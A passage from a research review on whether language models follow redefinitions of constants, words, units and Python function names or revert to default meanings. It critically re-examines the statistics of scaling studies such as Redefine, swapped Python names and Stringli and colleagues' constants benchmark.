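The patches had strong effects in three places. Patching the changed words or code gave a median recovery of 1.01, peaking around layer 2. Patching the last token of the prompt gave 1.00, peaking between layers 23 and 26. In between, patching tokens that were identical in both versions gave a median recovery of 0.52, around layers 10 and 11. The median run had only one such *carrier token*.

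The two large figures are the least surprising, because replacing the changed word's activation at layer 2 is close to changing the prompt, and replacing the final token's activation near the last layer is close to copying the answer. The carrier tokens are more informative about the mechanism, but 0.52 is a generous estimate because Abdelsalam and colleagues took the best layer for each token and counted a token as a carrier only if its recovery reached 0.3.

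In one example, changing "even" to "odd" in the text above the code altered the activation of the 0 in the code's test for even numbers, and copying that activation shifted the predicted output. The misleading word had apparently affected how the model processed the code before the text and the code could compete at the output. Wang's results suggest something similar on a smaller scale, at the word "big".

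When a constant is redefined, the tokens between the definition and the answer are therefore worth patching. In the circle question, the word "circle" might carry forward either the old or the new value. Wang patched only the words that state or repeat the definition, and would have missed any token in between that carried a value.

The code study doesn't show which logit decides the answer, because Abdelsalam and colleagues report how much of the margin each patch recovered without splitting it into a rise in one answer's logit and a fall in the other's. The misleading meaning also appears in the prompt, so it needn't come from a strong stored association.

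### What each explanation gains or loses

These results support the view that the stored value is too strong, but in a weaker form than simple addition. Stronger defaults cause more interference in three of Wang's four families, and replacing the familiar word mainly lowers the default. But only about a tenth of a difference in the default's lead shows up in the margin. The two kinds of evidence also come from different prompts, and the patches cover only opposites, the one family in which the default's lead made no clear difference. They therefore can't explain why the lead matters in the other three.

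If the new meaning had failed to arrive in Wang's prompts, we would expect the familiar word to reduce support for the stipulated answer, but the logits show little sign of that. *CoRect* (2026) describes a related pattern in 500 questions where a model's knowledge could conflict with other information. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer, and in 128 of those it stayed first until the last layer. The correct answer was available and then lost, which is hard to reconcile with a value that never arrives. But the fall in rank could mean either that the correct answer weakened or that a rival overtook it.

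The new value could still arrive late in the circle question, which, unlike Wang's prompts, omits the defined word and requires a calculation. The carrier tokens in code make it more plausible that the new value is lost along the way, because the information passes through a few positions in the middle layers.

The shallow slope fits the idea that definitions act as evidence in the model, as the example with two readings shows. That idea can also explain why, in Goworek and Dubossarsky's study, an ordinary use of the redefined word weakened the stipulated answer without strengthening the default. A strong stored value would not produce that pattern. But nothing after the definition in Wang's prompts would make it more or less credible, so they don't test whether such evidence affects the model's answer.

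The wording of the definition affected interference, but the direction of the effect varied by model. Average interference was 3.15 in the game wording and 1.75 in the technical document. Switching from the game wording to the technical document reduced interference from 5.00 to 0.82 in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B but raised it from 1.68 to 3.23 in the untuned Gemma-2-9B. Wang scored answers given immediately after the question, so these results don't test the other half of that explanation, the lack of written steps.

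## Whether larger and newer models revert more often

Larger models usually follow instructions better than smaller ones, which should make reversion rarer, but they have also learned the default values better, which should make it more common. In the additive picture, support for the new value and support for the old one both grow with size, so the margin between them can move in either direction. The best-known studies report that larger models revert more. Their evidence is strong for models from 2022 and 2023 but much weaker for later ones.

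### The Redefine task

The claim that larger models revert more often goes back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022 and 2023 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The organisers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, one of which was Xudong Shen's Redefine. One item reads "Redefine π as 462. Q: What is the first digit of π?" and offers the answers 4 and 3. The answer to which the model assigns the higher probability counts as its choice, and random guessing scores 50%. The task has 1,244 items, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

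*Inverse Scaling* compares several companies' model series, each made up of models of different sizes trained in a similar way. In every series, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above chance, while more than half of the largest scored at or below it.

Wei and colleagues give exact figures for Google's PaLM models. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the original prompts and then with one solved example before each question.

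| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| One solved item | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

With over a thousand items, the sampling error is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain a fall of 27 points. But the smallest model's high score may not mean that it understood the redefinitions. In the item about pi, the right answer, 4, is the first digit of the 462 in the prompt, whereas 3 appears nowhere. Another item says to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 50+47, with 5 and 9 as the options, and again only the right answer is visible in the prompt. A model that merely favours digits it has just read would get both items right, and would lose this advantage once it learned to recall pi or add two numbers.

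Adding the solved item to the prompt raised the largest model's score by 25 points and lowered the smallest model's by 7. The largest model could evidently apply many redefinitions that it had ignored under the original prompt, but it needed a clearer indication of the task.

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the prize tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In Redefine, the easier task is to answer with the symbol's usual meaning. In their account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the easier one, and the largest models can ignore it. Accuracy should then fall and later recover as models get larger, as it did with PaLM on six of the eleven prize tasks. This explanation fits Redefine poorly, because the smallest PaLM model scored well above chance and accuracy did not recover with the largest.

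Redefine is easy to confuse with Redefine Math, which won a prize in the first round of the contest. Redefine Math contains only mathematical redefinitions, while Redefine also gives new meanings to words. Written steps raised the largest PaLM model to perfect scores on most of Redefine Math, but only to 71% on Redefine.

*Emergent inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) used Redefine Math to test whether more training has the same effect as more parameters. It measured seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. The smaller models improved or stayed level. The two largest got worse with more training, although such models generally improve at other tasks over the same period.

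This result bears on newer models too, since they usually train on far more text than older ones of the same size. However, the Pythia models were not further trained to follow instructions, unlike nearly all models now in use. Michaelov and Bergen also chose their four tasks from the contest's winners, so they already knew that larger models did worse on them.

### Swapped function names in Python

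Redefinition is cleaner in programming because the language determines which answer is right. In Python, `len` returns the length of a list or text, and `print` displays something on the screen. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. After that, displaying the length of x requires `len(print(x))`.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public code repositories and put a line that swapped two names before each. They compared the probability each model gave the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave a corrected version. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability every time.

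Since accuracy can't fall below zero, they compared models by their loss, which for two options is

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

Here the margin is the log-probability of the corrected code minus that of the original. A margin of −5 gives a loss of about 5 and a margin of −10 a loss of about 10, so the loss keeps rising as the preference for the wrong code grows. The loss rose with model size in OpenAI's GPT-3 models (0.35 to 175 billion parameters) and Meta's OPT models, with correlations between log size and log loss of 0.97 and 0.94 respectively. The trend was mostly flat in Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had extra training on code.

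The preference for the wrong code was weaker when the swap involved functions that don't come with Python. Training presumably ties those names less firmly to one use, so this fits the view that a stronger default causes more trouble. But the growth of the loss with size has another possible cause. The wrong code is the real text of a published function, and a larger model is better at predicting real code, or may even have memorised it. That would lower the margin whether or not the prompt contained a swap. To measure the response to the swap itself, a researcher would have to score the same two versions without the first line:

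effect of the swap = margin with the swap line − margin without it

In an invented example, a small model's margin rises from −6 to −5 when the line is present, and a large model's rises from −15 to −10. The large model has the higher loss, but the line raised its margin five times as much.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also asked four chat models which of the two programs was more likely to be correct. The two Claude models chose the right program in 10% to 18% of cases, and the presumably larger one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 first wrote `print(len(x))`, then correctly explained what the swap did. It gave `len(print(x))` only after the user had twice asked whether its code was right.

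### Fifteen constants and sixteen units

In a more recent study, the largest of redefined constants, Stringli and colleagues tested 19 models from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon, released up to early 2025. They gave each of fifteen constants five new values. The constants include pi, *e*, the speed of light, the square root of 2, infinity and zero. The new values for pi are shown here.

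| Kind of redefinition | New value of pi |
|---|---|
| Near | 4.5 |
| Distant | 500 |
| Absurd | −10 |
| Swap with a constant of similar size | The golden ratio, about 1.618 |
| Swap with a constant of very different size | Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The term "swap" is slightly misleading, because the prompt changes only one of the two constants. Unlike the other redefinitions, a swap names the new value without stating it. To use it, the model must recall that number from its weights as well as set the original value aside.

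Stringli and colleagues asked questions at all three levels in both free-form and multiple-choice form, and used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare each answer with those expected under the new and default values. A similar set of tests redefined sixteen units, for instance by making a minute 100, 500 million or −50 seconds long.

All 19 models sometimes used the default value. The main evidence that larger models revert more often comes from the hardest questions after the hardest swaps. With free-form answers, Meta's Llama models reverted in 20% of cases at 8 billion parameters, 33% at 70 billion and 53% at 405 billion. Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less flexibly.

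### What remains of the Llama trend

With fifteen constants, each answer is worth 6.7 percentage points, and the three Llama figures correspond to three, five and eight default answers. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.13 for the difference between the smallest and the largest model. This means a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in eight if both models reverted at the same underlying rate.

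To revert, a model must also be able to produce the default answer, and the smallest Llama model answered only eight of the fifteen hardest questions correctly when the prompt redefined nothing. A fairer measure divides the number of default answers by the number of questions the model can answer correctly without a redefinition.

| Llama model | Correct without redefinition | Default answers after the swap | Default answers divided by correct ones |
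|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 38% |
| 70B | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 42% |
| 405B | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 73% |

The difference between the two smaller models almost disappears. The 405B model still stands out, but only because it gave three more default answers than the 70B model and one fewer correct answer when nothing was redefined.

The division assumes that a default answer after the swap comes from a question the model could already answer, which isn't always true. Mistral Large got eight questions right without a redefinition and gave eleven default answers after the swap, a ratio of 138%. At least three of those eleven must have been on questions it had got wrong before, so either its answers or the grading varied between runs. If one model can change by three answers, a difference of three between two models is weak evidence that size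 matters.

The smaller Llama models also refused more often, and a refusal can't count as a reversion. Stringli and colleagues therefore recalculated the rates without refusals. The next table gives the percentage of default answers for free-form questions, before and after this correction.

| Redefinition and question | 8B | 70B | 405B | 8B, no refusals | 70B, no refusals | 405B, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
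| Hardest swap, easiest question | 20 | 33 | 27 | 50 | 33 | 27 |
| Hardest swap, simple operation | 27 | 13 | 7 | 40 | 14 | 7 |
| Hardest swap, hardest question | 20 | 33 | 53 | 27 | 36 | 57 |
| Absurd value, hardest question | 13 | 13 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 27 |

With refusals excluded, larger Llama models reverted less often on the two easier questions, and only one row still shows a clear rise with size. These percentages are based on even fewer answers than before (the 50% is three out of six), so the falling trends call for as much caution as the rising one.

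Multiple choice gives better evidence for the original claim. For the hardest swaps and questions, the default rates were 20%, 73% and 93%, and a rise from three to fourteen default answers is very unlikely to be chance. Leaving out refusals changes only the first figure, to 30%. The smallest model also left some multiple-choice questions blank, which lowered its rate further. But the options included the default answer, so this format tests whether a model can avoid choosing a familiar number in the prompt, and a larger model is better at recognising that number.

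Stringli and colleagues also found that, across all 19 models, those that did better on the hardest questions without a redefinition gave more default answers after the hardest swaps, with correlations of 0.67 for free-form answers and 0.75 for multiple choice. They take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on their prior knowledge. But differences in how many questions the models can answer would produce much the same pattern on their own. If every model reverted on exactly half of the questions it could answer without a redefinition, one that could answer 80% would revert on 40% of all questions, and one that could answer 20% would revert on 10%. The correlation would be perfect even though all the models had the same tendency to revert on questions they could answer.

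### Default answers that make sense

Some answers counted as reversions may not be mistakes. After the hardest swap for pi, the expected answer to "What is the Earth's surface area?" is about a tenth of a square nanometre. A model that gives the usual figure may have read the prompt as renaming "pi" without changing the Earth's actual area. The same reading would also justify giving the usual length for the diagonal of a square after a prompt redefines the square root of 2.

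Eleven of the fifteen hardest questions don't mention the redefined constant by name or symbol. Most second-level questions do, as in "What is π multiplied by 3?", and on those, larger Llama models gave the default answer less often. Larger models may follow a redefinition when the question mentions the constant and otherwise assume that the question is about the real world. However, the hardest questions are also harder in other ways, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models chose the default value or failed to look up the new one.

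The results for units partly test whether repeating a redefined name in the question reduces reversion, because a question about a redefined minute or kilogram usually names the unit. Models generally reverted less often for units than for constants. Stringli and colleagues suggest that this is because calculations use the values of units less often, but the repeated name could also have reduced reversion.

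They report that models also revert more often with size when units are redefined, but their figures for the hardest questions don't show this. The table shows the percentage of default answers in the free-form setting.

| Model | Distant value | Absurd value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 12.5 | 25 |
| Llama 70B | 25 | 12.5 |
| Llama 405B | 12.5 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.75 | 31.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.25 | 31.25 |
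| Mistral Large | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The smallest and largest Llama models reverted at the same rate, and Mistral Large reverted less than either of the two smaller Mistral models. But with sixteen units, the Mistral models differ by only three answers on absurd values, so these figures don't establish that reversion falls with size either.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but their release order is known, so the same study allows a rough comparison by age. The next table covers free-form answers to the hardest questions after the hardest swaps.

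| Claude model | Correct without redefinition (%) | Default answers after the swap (%) | Default answers divided by correct ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant 1 | 47 | 47 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 Opus | 80 | 53 | 67 |
| 3 Haiku | 67 | 40 | 60 |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 87 | 60 | 69 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 93 | 40 | 43 |

The share of default answers shows no trend, but the newer models could answer far more of the questions without a redefinition, and they reverted less relative to that number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 2 both gave 40% default answers, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer more than twice as many questions without a redefinition. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering made little difference.

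Claude 3.7 Sonnet never gave the default answer when units had distant or absurd redefinitions, at any question level or in either format. Its accuracy without redefinition was between 88% and 100%, so an inability to produce the default answers can't explain their absence. At least for this kind of redefinition, a model that answers accurately with the default value can still avoid reverting to it.

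The effect of further training to follow instructions also seems to have changed over time. In the study of Python names, OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were early examples of such training, did worse than the GPT-3 models they came from. Later evidence on small models suggests that the training helps.

### Interference in small models

In Wang's regression on default strength, which covered eleven models with up to 9 billion parameters, interference fell by 0.32 units for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size and by 0.74 units with instruction tuning. If the logarithm is natural, going from 2 to 9 billion parameters would reduce interference by about half a unit, a sizeable part of average effects between 1.3 and 2.7.

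The estimate for size is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (−0.44 to −0.19) suggests. The regression has 7,744 observations but only eleven models, and the interval accounts for repeated items but not for the small number of models. Because the regression adjusts for model family, the size comparison depends mainly on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, the only families with two sizes. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average interference of all eleven models, so interference rose with size in that pair, and the overall decrease with size must come from the other comparisons.

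Wang's result and the Llama trend don't necessarily conflict. The model sizes in the two studies barely overlap, and interference can fall while the number of default answers stays the same. The tasks also differ, since Wang's prompts repeat the redefined word and need no calculation. That makes them more like the second-level questions about constants, where larger Llama models also did better. The two studies would be consistent if larger size helped models follow definitions in simple questions but did not help, or even hurt, when they had to infer that a question involved a redefined constant.

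Yu and colleagues' study of false capitals found the opposite of Wang's trend, but in older models without instruction tuning.

### Redefined operators in 2026

Few tests of redefinition cover models from 2026 or shortly before. The most direct is a February 2026 study by Thota and colleagues, which used thirty logic and circuit problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each scored 90% overall, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%.

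The lower scores on redefined operators and gates, between 71% and 86%, come from only seven problems. For a model that gets six of seven right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to almost 100%. One different answer would have given Gemini the same score as the others. The study shows that leading models could still ignore a one-line redefinition in early 2026. It doesn't show how often they do, and it included no older or smaller models for comparison.

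The shares of the five error types in its breakdown should sum to 100%, as they do for Gemini, but they sum to only 33% for Claude and 67% for ChatGPT. A separate list of individual failures shows three wrong answers for each of those two models, which matches their overall scores. Both models missed the same two flip-flop questions by assuming details that the problem left open, but the breakdown shows no errors of that kind for either model.

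The list marks eight of Gemini's answers as wrong, but a score of 80% on thirty problems implies six. Only one of the eight clearly ignores a redefinition, although a score of 71% on the seven problems with redefinitions implies two wrong answers. The individual examples are still useful, but the error types can't show how common reversion is relative to other mistakes.

Larger tests with redefined operators suggest that the best reasoning models have improved a lot. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested models on short programs with swapped operators. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well with these as with ordinary operators, whereas Llama-3.3 70B nearly always failed. The two models differ in size, age and training, so the gap doesn't show which of the three matters, but it is evidence against a general rule that more capable models revert more.

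A search of arXiv found no test of redefined constants or operators on the leading models of late 2026. The newest study of redefinition, published in October by Goworek and Dubossarsky, used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from 2024. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest current models still answer 12.57 to the circle question, and neither the old curves for Redefine nor the Llama figures are a good basis for guessing.

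A useful test would compare several sizes of one model family, and older and newer versions of the same size. It would count reversions only on questions that each model answers correctly without a redefinition, and would include the same questions about x as a control. It would separate questions that mention the constant from those that leave it out. It would need many more than fifteen questions. To detect a difference between reversion rates of 40% and 50% four times out of five, a researcher would need nearly 400 questions per model, or somewhat fewer if every model answers the same ones.
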